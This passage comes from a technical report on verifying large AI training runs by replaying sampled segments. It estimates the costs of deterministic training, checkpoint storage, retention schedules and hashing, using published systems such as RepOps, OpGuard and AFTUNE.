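The measurements on eight chips covered only one way of dividing the work, in which each chip stores a slice of the weights and processes its own share of the batch. Large runs usually combine several methods. Pipeline parallelism, which gives different layers to different chips, causes little trouble because the chips pass results along on a fixed schedule. Tensor parallelism is harder to make reproducible. It splits individual weight matrices across the chips in one machine, typically eight, so each chip calculates only part of a result. The chips must then add their parts together in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

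On H100 machines, the fastest way to add partial results from different chips uses the switch that connects the chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this method stopped giving repeatable results for messages above 128 megabytes. They found two deterministic settings, which reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%, and they call the slower one unusable. A single sequence of 8,192 tokens in a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B produces a 268-megabyte message, so a frontier run could easily exceed the limit.

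It is unclear how much this would slow a whole run. In one appendix, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues first estimate that the better of the two settings could add 6 to 10% to the step time. They then argue that the effect is probably small because the chips can calculate while they communicate, and give the example of a 100-megabyte message that takes only 0.6 milliseconds. But the fast method can already handle a message that small deterministically. They leave the question open until someone tests a complete run, and their total of about 2 to 10% for the developer's overhead excludes any penalty for tensor parallelism. If the pessimistic estimate is right, determinism could cost as much as $18 million on the reference run.

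They also suggest that a programmer could write a special routine that adds the parts in a fixed order at full speed, because the chips in a machine always have the same connections and exchange messages of the same size. There is some evidence that this works on newer hardware. *Interaction Models* (2026), an announcement of a new kind of conversational model from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes fast, deterministic routines for the same kind of sum on Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. These routines also use the switch, and they produce the same bits even when the work is divided somewhat differently.

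### What DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reported

Neither DeepSeek nor Thinking Machines published a measurement of the overhead of deterministic training by itself, though some advocates of verification cite both companies as evidence that this overhead is small in practice. The advocates say that the overhead is minimal at DeepSeek and about 5% at Thinking Machines, which is close to what the companies published.

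*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 models, describes deterministic operations "with minimal performance overhead" but gives no figure. It explains how the company avoided some of the usual slowdowns. In the attention backward pass, each processor adds its contributions to a separate buffer, and the program then sums the buffers in a fixed order. This keeps the processors from having to wait for one another, but requires more memory and an extra round of addition. DeepSeek also replaced Nvidia's standard matrix library with its own, which it reports matches or beats a common technique for speeding up the work in most of the cases that matter. A small overhead is therefore plausible, but "minimal" could mean 0.5% or 3%, a difference of $2.5 million on the reference run.

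Thinking Machines reports an overhead of less than 5% of total running time, but for a different property, batch invariance, which means that a token gets the same result whatever else the chip is processing alongside it. The company wanted the model to calculate exactly the same probabilities during training as when it generates text. For an inspector, 5% could be too high, because replaying a batch with the same division of work doesn't require batch invariance. It could also be too low, because the company's explanation of its attention routine concerns text generation and doesn't mention the backward pass. Thinking Machines adds that its batch-invariant version was for a while faster than the ordinary one because it had better communication routines, so the measured overhead also depends on how well the ordinary version is tuned.

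These reports are more informative about what developers would do without inspections. DeepSeek wanted determinism because it makes faults easier to find and helps researchers trace sudden jumps in the loss. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, say that the industry is increasingly adopting determinism as standard practice. For a developer that already trains deterministically, this line adds no cost, though its gross cost is still several million dollars.

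### Identical bits on different chips

Deterministic training helps only an inspector who has the developer's kind of chip. An inspector who can't obtain such chips, or doesn't trust them, would need training that produces the same bits on different kinds of chip. Gensyn, a company that builds systems for distributed machine learning, has written a library, RepOps, that provides this. RepOps began as part of *Verde*, a system by Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) that lets a customer give the same job to several contractors. If their results differ, *Verde* narrows the disagreement to a single operation, and a referee recomputes only that operation. The contractors and the referee may have different hardware, so those who compute honestly must get the same bits whatever hardware they use.

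Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain what this requires. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every device, even where a chip would be faster with another order. It also removes three less obvious differences:

- Some chips calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one operation and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. RepOps always rounds twice.
- Apple's graphics chips treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. RepOps turns them into zero everywhere.
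- Different chips produce different random numbers from the same seed. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the way a chip divides up the work has no effect.

Gensyn used the library to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, on six machines with eight H100s each. Donaghy and colleagues compared the library's speed with that of ordinary PyTorch on the same architecture and data. Their speed figures exclude the time spent on hashing.

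| Software | Tokens per second, one machine | Times slower than PyTorch | Tokens per second, six machines | Times slower than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit numbers | 288,000 | – | 1,136,000 | – |
| RepOps, 16-bit numbers | 23,600 | 12.2 | 129,100 | 8.8 |
| RepOps, 8-bit integers | 42,100 | 6.8 | 217,500 | 5.2 |

Gensyn trained the released model with 8-bit integers for most of the arithmetic. Integer sums are exact, so the order of addition doesn't matter and RepOps can use the chip's fast matrix units. However, the comparison with 16-bit PyTorch makes RepOps look somewhat better than it should, because the 8-bit model's loss was about 0.2 higher after 400 billion tokens, a noticeable gap for a language model.

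The smaller slowdown on six machines is also a little misleading. It shrank because PyTorch lost more of its speed, not because RepOps became more efficient. PyTorch spends a larger part of each step waiting for data, and the network between Gensyn's machines was slow. A frontier cluster has much faster connections, so the single-machine ratio of 6.8 is probably the better guide to how much the arithmetic slows training.

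At that ratio, the reference run would take a year and a half and cost an extra 580 million dollars, a thousand times the cost of replaying 29 segments. Even the ratio of 5.2 would add 420 million dollars. Donaghy and colleagues see room for improvement, but the largest target they name for it is hashing, which these figures already exclude.

Communication between machines might add more overhead at a larger scale. To fix the order of addition, Gensyn has the machines exchange their gradients in pairs, over several rounds. This took 1.13 times as long as Nvidia's standard method on two machines, 1.59 times on four and 3.54 times on six (the method works best when the number of machines is a power of two). The number of rounds rises with the size of the cluster, reaching 11 for the 2,048 machines of the reference run. Runs on matching hardware may not need any of this, because Nvidia's default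 method for adding numbers across the network was already deterministic in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' tests with two machines.

Gensyn accepted the slowdown because it wanted members of the public to check the model on whatever devices they own, so it could not rely on matching chips. An inspector of frontier runs would save a great deal of money by instead buying a few chips of the kind the developer uses.

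### A log of rounding decisions

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) looked for a compromise in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. In their method, the developer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the result after each operation. Results from two kinds of chip usually differ only in the extra digits, so rounding removes the difference. Rounding fails when a number lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. If one chip gets 1.2499 and another gets 1.2501, rounding to one decimal place gives 1.2 on the first and 1.3 on the second. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded such numbers, and the inspector uses the log to round them the same way.

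This method reproduced training exactly across three kinds of Nvidia chip in tests on an image classifier with 23 million parameters and on GPT-2 with 117 million. It calculates in 64 bits and rounds to 32. The tests showed that different chips can produce identical results without special arithmetic for each, but the cost rises steeply for a frontier model.

One problem is that the method, used unchanged on the reference run, would make the arithmetic about 15 times slower. An H100 can perform at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with 989 trillion in the 16-bit format that large runs mostly use. A version for 16-bit training might be much faster, since chips already keep 32-bit totals when adding 16-bit numbers and round afterwards. But large runs also keep some quantities in 32 bits throughout, such as the main copy of the weights, and these would still need wider arithmetic.

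The other cost is storage. Suppose the log has one entry for every number and each entry has three possible values: round up, round down or no instruction. Five entries fit into a byte. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list six main sets of intermediate results in each layer of Llama 3.1 405B, totaling about 8.5 million numbers per token across the model. The reference run processes about 16 million tokens a step, so the log would take up about 28 terabytes for each step and 28 million terabytes for the run, not counting the backward pass. A log that listed only the doubtful numbers would be smaller. If its training is deterministic, the developer could also wait until the segments are drawn and write the log while rerunning them. The full log for 5,800 steps would still take up more than 160,000 terabytes.

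### Keeping a whole fleet deterministic

The percentages above assume that determinism works once the developer has switched it on, but critics object that it is too fragile to rely on. Exact replay fails if a single operation out of millions varies, and developers constantly change their software, replace broken chips and combine different generations of hardware. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of Michigan and ByteDance, says that one library upgrade can be enough to break bitwise determinism on a fleet of mixed hardware. It mentions that the developers of Google's language model PaLM could restart from any checkpoint and get identical bits, but only by tightly controlling all the hardware and software. The paper says this level of control is rare outside such custom-built systems.

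Zhou and colleagues note that Nvidia's matrix library repeats its results only when the software version, chip architecture and number of active processors on the chip stay the same. The developer must also fix the pattern in which the chips add their results together. Engineers at ByteDance once took three days to discover that two types of machine were adding numbers in different orders because they were connected differently.

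Other failures come from unnoticed programming errors. During a ByteDance run on about a thousand chips, a seven-year-old flaw in one of PyTorch's standard operations corrupted a few numbers on a single chip just after step 3,080. Two parts of the program were writing to the same place, so the result depended on timing. If an inspector had sampled that segment, the replay would not have matched the record, even though the developer had done nothing wrong.

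Zhou and colleagues answer this objection in the same paper. Their tool, OpGuard, fixes the sources of variation that engineers can control, such as random seeds, the choice of operations and the order of sums across chips, without trying to make every part of the system deterministic. It treats any remaining difference as a probable fault. OpGuard calculates a short fingerprint of the numbers entering and leaving each main operation, then finds the first place where two runs differ. ByteDance had used it in production for eight months, on jobs with up to 512 chips. Engineers could match runs bit for bit even when the code had changed several times between them, and sometimes when the runs used different training software.

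A software update doesn't have to make earlier steps impossible to replay. The developer's log already lists the software versions, and the inspector can install the right one if the developer has kept a copy. But old software may eventually stop working on new chips.

ByteDance's experience is weaker evidence for inspections than for debugging, because its engineers trust one another. When they first apply OpGuard to a new model, they typically find two to ten harmless differences, for example in unused padding, and spend two or three minutes dismissing each one. An inspector can't take a developer's word that a difference is harmless. The fingerprints are also too simple to resist deliberate deception, since swapping two rows of numbers leaves them unchanged.

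A similar tool with secure hashes could still make disputes cheaper. The developer and the inspector would each rerun the disputed segment with it to find the first operation where their results differ. OpGuard's most thorough mode makes training take 1.8 to 1.95 times as long. A 200-step segment of the reference run normally costs $20,000, so the two reruns would cost less than $80,000 in total if the overhead is the same on a much larger cluster.

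Faulty hardware is harder to deal with. ByteDance found 21 machines that had passed the manufacturers' tests but sometimes produced wrong results during training without any error message. If the original run used such a machine, the developer's rerun and the inspector's rerun would match each other but not the record, just as they would if the developer had falsified it. OpGuard has a lighter mode that checks for these faults continuously during training. It adds at most 1% to the running time, which would cost up to $1 million on the reference run.

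## Storing checkpoints and training batches

An inspector who samples at random could ask for any checkpoint, so in the simplest scheme the developer keeps all of them until the inspector chooses. For the reference run, the checkpoints take up thousands of terabytes, and storing them can cost many times more than replay. The training text takes up very little space by comparison.

### The size of a checkpoint

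Large runs mostly calculate with 16-bit (2-byte) weights, so the reference run's weights take up 810 gigabytes. The full training state is seven times larger.

| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | Size for 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 0.81 terabytes |
| 32-bit master copy of the weights | 4 | 1.62 terabytes |
| Adam's average of past gradients | 4 | 1.62 terabytes |
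| Adam's average of past squared gradients | 4 | 1.62 terabytes |
| Total | 14 | 5.67 terabytes |

The master copy exists because 16-bit numbers are too coarse to record small updates. In the usual format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. The master copy accumulates such changes until they are large enough to change the 16-bit weight.

The total varies between developers. A developer that recovers the 16-bit weights by rounding the master copy can leave them out of the file, which reduces its size to 4.86 terabytes. Donaghy and colleagues trained Gensyn's OPEN-1B without a master copy, keeping its weights in 16 bits and each of Adam's two averages in 32. That takes 10 bytes per parameter, which would come to 4.05 terabytes for the reference run. The random-number state and the position in the data add almost nothing.

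Adam's update rule shows why a copy of the weights alone is not enough to restart training. Leaving aside some small corrections, Adam updates its two averages at each step as follows, where *g* is the new gradient for one weight:

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

Adam moves each weight by η*m*/√*v*, where η is the learning rate and *m* and *v* are running averages of the gradient *g* and its square. OPEN-1B sets β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, so nine tenths of *m* comes from earlier steps. Suppose a weight's gradient alternates between +1 and −1 from one batch to the next. The positive and negative values nearly cancel in *m*, while *v* stays at 1, so the weight moves by only about 0.05η at each step. If a program restarts without the averages, it has only one gradient, and Adam's correction for fresh starts makes *m* equal to *g* and *v* equal to *g*². The weight then moves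 by the full η, about 19 times too far. The replay would depart from the record at the first step, even if the developer had been honest.

### The size of the whole record

Jia and colleagues give a formula for the storage that the checkpoints require. With *L* for the segment length, it is

storage = (*E* × *S* / *L*) × |*W*|

where *E* is the number of passes through the data, *S* is the number of steps in each pass and |*W*| is the size of one set of weights. If the developer shows the inspector its data only on request, it must also keep the dataset. *E* × *S* is the total number of steps, which is 1,000,000 for the reference run. Because that run uses Adam, |*W*| has to stand for the whole training state. Counting only the weights would understate the total sevenfold.

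Saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps then takes 5.7 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), and saving one every 100 steps takes 57 petabytes. The 200-step segments in the earlier examples would require 28 petabytes.

Jia and colleagues argue that their method needs no additional storage because developers already commonly save a checkpoint after each pass through the data. They trained their image classifiers for 200 passes of 390 steps each, and with one checkpoint per pass, the reproduction error was still well below the distance between two independently trained models. But language models are usually trained on most of their data only once or a few times. OPEN-1B finished training after 0.89 of a pass, so saving once per pass would have produced no intermediate checkpoints.

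OPEN-1B's developers instead released a checkpoint for every 100 steps of its 80,957-step training run. At 10 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint is about 16 gigabytes and the whole set is about 13 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. At the same spacing, the reference run's checkpoints would take more than 4,000 times as much storage, because each is about 350 times larger and there would be 12 times as many.

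A frontier developer has enough storage for a record of this size. Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models describes a 240-petabyte storage system for pre-training. Saving checkpoints every 1,000 steps would fill about 2% of it, and saving them every 100 steps would fill about 24%.

The price of storage is less certain. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that storing 81 terabytes would cost about $50,000 a year, or $617 per terabyte. At that rate, keeping the reference run's record for a year costs $3.5 million with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, $17.5 million with one every 200 and $35 million with one every 100. Replaying 29 segments of 200 steps costs only $580,000.

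Large developers probably pay much less than $617 per terabyte per year. At that price, Meta's 240 petabytes would cost $148 million a year, more than the whole reference run. The estimate is also for fast storage that the training cluster uses at every step, whereas an archive can use slower disks or tape because the inspector will read only a few of the files. At $100 per terabyte, the three records would cost about $0.6 million, $2.8 million and $5.7 million a year. Under Cankaya's rules, a file lost to a broken disk would mean a failed inspection, so a developer may want a second copy of everything, which would double the cost.

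### Text, images and video

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. If the developer stores each token as a 4-byte number, the training text takes up about 62 terabytes, as much as 11 checkpoints. Each step reads 62 megabytes of text, so one checkpoint takes up as much space as the text for about 90,000 steps. Storing all the batches for a year would cost $38,500 even at the higher price.

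The inspector needs only the text for the segments it draws, which is 362 gigabytes for 5,800 steps. When a run goes through its data repeatedly, different segments are likely to use different parts of the dataset. Jia and colleagues derive a formula for how much of the data an inspector would need in this case. If it replayed 1% of the steps in each of 200 passes, it would need about 87% of the data.

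A developer can avoid storing batches separately if it can regenerate them from the corpus. A random seed alone is usually not enough, because conventional data loaders change the order of the batches when the number of machines changes. Donaghy and colleagues designed a loader for OPEN-1B that produces the same order on any number of machines:

1. One random-number generator, started from the training seed, picks the source of the next document, such as web pages, code or mathematics.
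2. Other generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. Their starting values depend only on the seed, the source's name, the pass and the file.
3. The program joins the documents into one long stream and cuts it into windows of 4,097 tokens.
4. Only then does it divide the windows among the chips.

At each checkpoint, the developer saves how many documents the program has taken from each source, the state of the generator that picks sources, and the unfinished window. An inspector with a single chip can use this small record and the corpus to rebuild the batches that 48 chips processed. Gensyn tested this during the run, when engineering problems forced it to restart training from earlier checkpoints. Each time, it used hashes to compare the repeated steps with the original ones.

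To regenerate batches from a seed, the developer must keep the corpus exactly as it was. If it removes one document, perhaps because of a copyright claim, the rest of the stream shifts and every later batch from that source changes. If the developer had stored the batches separately, it would lose only the batches containing that document. Since text is cheap to store, a developer might reasonably keep both the seed and the batches.

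Images and video can take up far more space than text. If a run also uses 5 billion images of 200 kilobytes each, they take up 1 petabyte, as much as 176 checkpoints. Ten million hours of video at 1 gigabyte an hour would take up 10 petabytes, more than all the checkpoints if the developer saves one every 1,000 steps. A seeded order helps more here because the developer doesn't have to store a second copy of the files. However, the developer must also keep the software that decodes, crops and resizes them, since a different version could produce slightly different pixels. If a fixed program turns the images into tokens before training starts, the batches become small again, but the inspector also has to check that program's output.

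Storing the corpus may add little to the cost of inspection, because most developers would keep it anyway for their next model. The exception is text that a model generates during its own training, which the developer may have to store just for inspection.

### Keeping only recent steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a rolling window, in which the developer saves the weights at every step but keeps only the latest 100 copies. For a model with 405 billion parameters, this takes 81 terabytes, which they estimate would be less than 0.1% of the cost of the run. Keeping every copy would take 810 petabytes.

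The reference run takes 7 seconds a step, so the developer overwrites each copy after less than 12 minutes, and the inspector has to act before then. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that to sample from the whole run afterwards, the inspector needs either all the copies or permanent checkpoints from which to recompute them. Their figure of 81 terabytes doesn't include those checkpoints, so it is not an estimate of the storage needed to sample the finished run.

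Storing only the weights in the window also limits what the inspector can check. They can recompute a step's gradient from the weights and the batch, but not the update, which also requires Adam's averages. They could estimate the averages by recomputing the gradients for all 100 steps in the window, but this takes 100 times the computation and doesn't reproduce them bit for bit. Storing the full training state increases the window to 567 terabytes and costs about $350,000 a year.

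### Drawing segments during the run

A longer window lets the inspector work at a more practical pace. Each day, the developer commits to that day's checkpoints, the inspector draws segments from them, and the developer deletes the checkpoints that no drawn segment needs. The reference run completes about 12,300 steps a day, which produces 62 checkpoints at 200-step spacing and takes up 350 terabytes. By the end of the run, the opening and closing checkpoints of 29 drawn segments take up another 329 terabytes. The total is less than 0.7 petabytes, compared with 28 petabytes for the full record. SciCheck's deletions after each pass reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

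If training is deterministic, the developer can discard the closing checkpoints as well, because the inspector can compare the result of the replay with the hash. A developer who keeps the full record can't save storage this way, because each closing checkpoint is also the opening checkpoint of the next segment.

The developer must commit to its record before it learns which samples will be checked, just as it must at the end of a run. In the scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor signs the latest part of the record to fix it, then reveals the random seed that selects the samples.

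Jin and colleagues warn that checks during a run can also show the developer how often the inspector checks and which parts of the run the inspector favours. The developer may then falsify the parts that seem less likely to be checked. They recommend checking only after training ends whenever possible. If an inspector has to start earlier, they advise changing the sampling strategy often and drawing segments uniformly. The independent draws that Nguyen and colleagues suggest for SciCheck would remove most of the problem, although the developer could still estimate how often draws occur.

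Once the developer deletes its checkpoints, the inspector can't go back and replay more segments. If an employee reports a year later that the developer used forbidden data around step 500,000, the hashes will still be there but the checkpoints will be gone. An inspector who finds a mismatch in one segment may also want to replay the neighbouring ones, so the developer should keep each day's checkpoints until the inspector has replayed that day's sampled segments.

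### Recomputing missing checkpoints

The developer can also commit to every checkpoint but keep only some of them, and recompute the others when the inspector asks. Jin and colleagues do this in AFTUNE, their system for auditing fine-tuning, which also has to store the values passing between groups of layers. The total is

storage = (*M* / *I*) × *C* + (*G* + 1) × *N* × *A*

Here *M* is the number of segments, and the developer keeps one of every *I* checkpoints, each of size *C*. *G* is the number of layer groups, *N* is the number of steps, and *A* is the size of the values and gradients that cross one boundary between groups in one step.

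In a test on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, using segments of eight steps and keeping one checkpoint in eight, the record of 128 steps took up 146 gigabytes. Each copy of the weights is 16 gigabytes, and the formula gives two copies, so the other 114 gigabytes or so must be values and gradients from the boundaries. Keeping all 16 checkpoints would have increased the record to about 370 gigabytes. Recomputing a missing checkpoint took 15 seconds in the worst case, while ordinary training for all 128 steps took 63 seconds.

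Those figures are for a simple optimizer that has no averages to save. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the record grew to 207 gigabytes, recomputation took 22 seconds, and the training slowdown rose from 21% to 33%. On a 14-billion-parameter model, doubling the segment length to 16 steps reduced storage from 206 to 179 gigabytes but increased recomputation time from 28 to 40 seconds.

Keeping fewer checkpoints saves much less storage with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA checkpoints are tiny, so keeping one in eight reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's record only from 117.5 to 114.8 gigabytes.

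AFTUNE's layer groups would be unworkable on the reference run. At each boundary between groups, every token has 16,384 values and as many gradients, which together take up 65 kilobytes in 16-bit numbers. Each step has 15.6 million tokens, so a single boundary produces about a terabyte per step and 1,000 petabytes over the run. An inspector who replays whole steps doesn't need these values, so only the first term of the formula remains.

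If the developer commits to a checkpoint every 200 steps but keeps only one every 1,000 steps, storage falls from 28 petabytes to 5.7. To reach the start of a sampled segment, someone must then rerun 400 steps on average, which costs $40,000 at the developer's own rate. For 29 sampled segments, this adds $1.16 million, twice the cost of the replay itself. Whether the saving is worth the extra computation depends on the segment length and on how long the developer has to keep the record.

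If the inspector does this rerun, it also checks the steps in between, because a false step there would keep the result from matching the committed hash. A rerun that the developer does out of the inspector's sight doesn't check those steps, because a developer that falsified them could secretly keep the checkpoint that follows them and hand it over without rerunning anything.

The recomputed checkpoint must match its hash exactly, so this method works only with deterministic training and matching hardware and software. Jin and colleagues also tested DINOv2-Giant, a vision model that contains operations with no deterministic version. They put the layers with those operations in separate groups and kept every checkpoint for those groups.

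Silent hardware errors, like those ByteDance found on 21 of its machines, are a more serious obstacle at frontier scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that one occurs roughly every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the reference run would have 320 to 3,200 errors, or one every 300 to 3,100 steps. Some might not change the weights. But if one does, nobody can recompute a checkpoint saved after it from one saved before it, and an honest developer will be unable to produce the file it committed to. An error inside a sampled segment would spoil an ordinary replay too, but the risk grows with the number of steps rerun.

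### Compression

Jia and colleagues halve their storage by rounding 32-bit weights to 16 bits when they save them, and report that this introduces minimal error. Rounding the master copy and Adam's averages the same way would reduce each checkpoint of the reference run to 2.4 terabytes. The replay would then start from slightly different numbers than the original segment did, so an inspector could not require identical bits and would need a tolerance that also covers the rounding.

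A developer could avoid this problem by rounding its own training state at every checkpoint and continuing from the rounded numbers, so that the saved copy is exact. But the developer would be changing the training run to save disk space, and would have to test whether this makes the model worse. Lossless compression doesn't carry this risk, but it saves less space because the last digits of the weights are close to random.

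### How long the developer keeps the record

The developer pays for storage for as long as it keeps the files, so the retention period can affect the cost more than checkpoint spacing does. The table uses a price of $617 per terabyte per year and assumes that the developer pays only for the space the record has filled so far.

| Record of the reference run | Cost during the 81-day run | Cost of each month afterwards | Total with one year's retention |
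|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 steps | $0.39 million | $0.29 million | $3.9 million |
| Every 200 steps | $1.9 million | $1.5 million | $19.4 million |
| Every 100 steps | $3.9 million | $2.9 million | $38.9 million |
| Every 200 steps, with daily draws and deletion | $0.07 million | $0.02 million | $0.3 million |

The developer has to keep the full record only until the inspector draws the segments. If the inspector draws them on the day training ends, the developer can delete almost everything else and store 29 segments for the year instead of 5,000. Each day of delay costs about $48,000 with checkpoints every 200 steps. Drawing at the end of the run costs about $1.9 million more than drawing daily, or 1.9% of the run's cost, but it keeps the developer from learning anything about the draws while it can still act on that information.

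A longer retention period is worth paying for if inspectors expect new evidence to emerge after the model is in use. The developer could then thin out the record instead of deleting it. Keeping one checkpoint every 10,000 steps takes 567 terabytes and costs $350,000 a year, or $1.75 million over five years. Reaching a particular segment would require recomputing up to 9,800 steps, at a cost of up to $980,000, but only if a suspicion arose. At the error rates Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give, a rerun of that length would probably run into several silent errors, so the thinned record would be useful only if the developer detected and corrected them during training.

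## Hashing and logging while the run is under way

Making the record can also slow training. The chips in a large run wait for one another at every step, so a pause on one soon idles all 16,384. On the reference run, each lost second costs about $14. A one-second pause would add $14 million if it happened at every step, but only $71,000 if it happened at every 200th step.

During training, a developer or inspector can record checkpoints, hashes and network traffic. These differ enormously in the amount of data they involve.

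| Record | Data per second, whole reference run | What it can hold up | What can overlap with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint every 200 steps | 4 gigabytes on average | The next weight update, until the copy has left the chips | Nearly all the copying and writing |
| Hash of the training state at every step | 0.8 terabytes | The next weight update | Copying and hashing |
| Hashes of intermediate values at every step | 38 terabytes | The chips' arithmetic, because hashing uses the same processors | Most of the hashing |
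| Traffic between machines | 30 terabytes for gradients alone, 1,600 at full capacity | Nothing, unless a tap makes a link fail | All the hashing |

### Writing checkpoints

The reference run saves 5.67 terabytes every 200 steps, or every 1,400 seconds, which averages about 4 gigabytes a second. The length of the stall depends on how fast the data can move in a burst. In the simplest method, every chip stops until the whole checkpoint is in storage, which lengthens the run by

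added time = average rate / burst speed

If the storage system accepts 40 gigabytes a second, each save takes 142 seconds and the run takes 10% longer, which costs $10 million. At 1,000 gigabytes a second, each save takes less than 6 seconds and the run takes 0.4% longer.

Asynchronous checkpointing avoids most of this wait. The chips copy their state into the ordinary memory of the machines that house them (the hosts) and resume training while the hosts write the copy to storage. If the cluster divides the training state evenly, each chip has to copy only 346 megabytes. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) gives the speed of the link from chip to host as 25 gigabytes a second or more, so the copy could take 14 milliseconds. Training need not stop even for that long, because the weights and optimizer values change only in the update at the end of a step. The program can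 copy them during the forward and backward passes, which take up most of the step. The storage system then has 1,400 seconds to write the data, so 4 gigabytes a second is enough.

Maurya and colleagues point out that most systems save checkpoints at far below the speed of the link, with reported rates of about 1 to 6 gigabytes a second. One reason is that the usual saving routine repackages data it could write directly. In their tests, repackaging took about 22% of the saving time. On the reference run, a blocking copy at 1 gigabyte a second would still take only a third of a second per checkpoint and cost about $25,000 over the whole run.

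Their own system trained models of up to 70 billion parameters 1.3 to 2.2 times as fast as older asynchronous systems did. A speedup of 2.2 times is possible only if the older system spent more than half its time on saving, so these tests presumably saved far more often than every 200 steps. *GoCkpt* (2025) tested intervals of 50 and 200 steps on models of up to about a billion parameters. It increased training speed by 7 to 40% over ordinary asynchronous saving and cut the stall to 3 or 4 milliseconds on the two smallest models. Such small models take short steps, so a given stall takes up a larger share of their training time than it would in the reference run.

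*GoCkpt* spreads each copy over several steps and uses the gradients to update the pieces copied earlier. An inspector who requires identical bits would have to confirm that the host's arithmetic for these updates exactly matches the chips'.

Reports from larger runs also suggest that the stalls are small. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the overhead of asynchronous checkpointing "negligible" and says that storage and network bandwidth limit how often the developers can save. A separate program on each machine writes the checkpoints, so it can finish one even if the training program crashes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that the chips in a 504-chip run were busy more than 99% of the time, with brief dips about every 2 hours and 13 minutes, apparently for saving. The reference run would save almost six times as often.

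Developers have their own reasons to save that often. According to Maurya and colleagues, the training of Llama 3 405B failed every 2.8 hours. At that rate, the reference run would fail about 700 times. With a checkpoint every 200 steps, each failure would destroy 100 steps of work on average, and all the failures together would destroy work equal to 7% of the run. A developer would therefore probably want to save more often than the inspector needs, so the inspection would add almost no stall time.

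The time lost recovering from failures is easy to confuse with the time spent saving checkpoints. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) puts the loss from checkpoint-based recovery at 3 to 5% of chip time on 32,000 chips. The developer would lose that time with or without an inspector.

### Hashing the training state

Sampled replay requires a hash of each kept checkpoint, which takes very little computation. Each of the reference run's 2,048 machines holds 2.8 gigabytes of a checkpoint. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a speed of about 1.9 processor cycles per byte for SHA-256, a standard hash function, on Intel processors with special instructions for it. At that speed, a single 3-gigahertz core on each machine would hash its share in less than two seconds, once every 23 minutes, and it can work from the copy in the host's memory while the chips continue training.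 The developer then hashes the list of 2,048 hashes to get one for the whole checkpoint. This simple Merkle tree also lets the developer prove later that one piece belongs to the checkpoint without handing over the rest.

Hashing the state at every step can slow training considerably. When training OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues hashed every chip's data, weights, optimizer values and gradients at each step. This took 5.77 to 5.96 seconds a step regardless of the number of machines, because each machine held a full copy of the model and hashed all of it. Adding machines shortened the rest of the step, so hashing's share of the running time rose from 4.9% on one machine to 9.3% on two, 16.7% on four and 21.4% on six. With six machines, turning off the hashing increased the speed from 169,400 to 217,400 tokens a second.

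The hashing speed gives a rough estimate of the cost for the reference run, though these percentages don't apply to it. Each of OPEN-1B's chips had about 2.4 gigabytes to hash, assuming 16-bit gradients, so it hashed about 0.4 gigabytes a second. A chip in the reference run would have about 0.4 gigabytes to hash. The same code would take about a second, adding 14% to each step and $14 million to the run. Hashing only every 200th step would reduce the added cost to $70,000.

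Donaghy and colleagues hashed on the host, and training waited while the data moved there. They expect that hashing on the chips would nearly eliminate this overhead. A hash function normally works through a file from beginning to end, which leaves most of a chip's processors idle. To use them efficiently, Jin and colleagues cut the data into fixed-size chunks, hash all the chunks at once on the chip, and have the host hash the list of results. *Sentry* (2025) takes a similar approach with three standard hash functions, including SHA-256, and also handles models whose layers are scattered across the chip's memory.

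Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a speed of 80 to 120 gigabytes a second for hashing on an H100. At that speed, a chip in the reference run would hash its share of the state in 3 to 5 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of a step. If a full system achieved this speed, hashing at every step would add little time to the run. When a replay failed to match, the inspector could use the hashes to find the first step at which it departed from the record.

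Part of the work can also overlap with the next step, as in Liu and Sharma's system, which commits to one step's data while checking the previous step. The system used up to 11% more memory, in addition to the slowdown of up to 19%, but both figures also cover its sketches and replays.

### Hashing intermediate values

The cryptographic scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues goes further and hashes intermediate results within each step. For every layer, the developer commits to six sets of numbers: the layer's input and output, the queries, keys and values, and the result of attention. They estimate that these numbers total 35 gigabytes a step for a model with 405 billion parameters and a batch of 2,048 tokens. The reference run's batch of 15.6 million tokens would produce about 265 terabytes a step, or 16 gigabytes per chip.

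They give three figures for the slowdown:

- 0.2% for a program that only reads the numbers from the chip's memory, which would cost $200,000 on the reference run
- 1.6 to 3.3% for their test kernel (a program that runs on the chip), or $1.6 to $3.3 million
- 0.5 to 1.5% for an optimized kernel, or $0.5 to $1.5 million, which is an estimate

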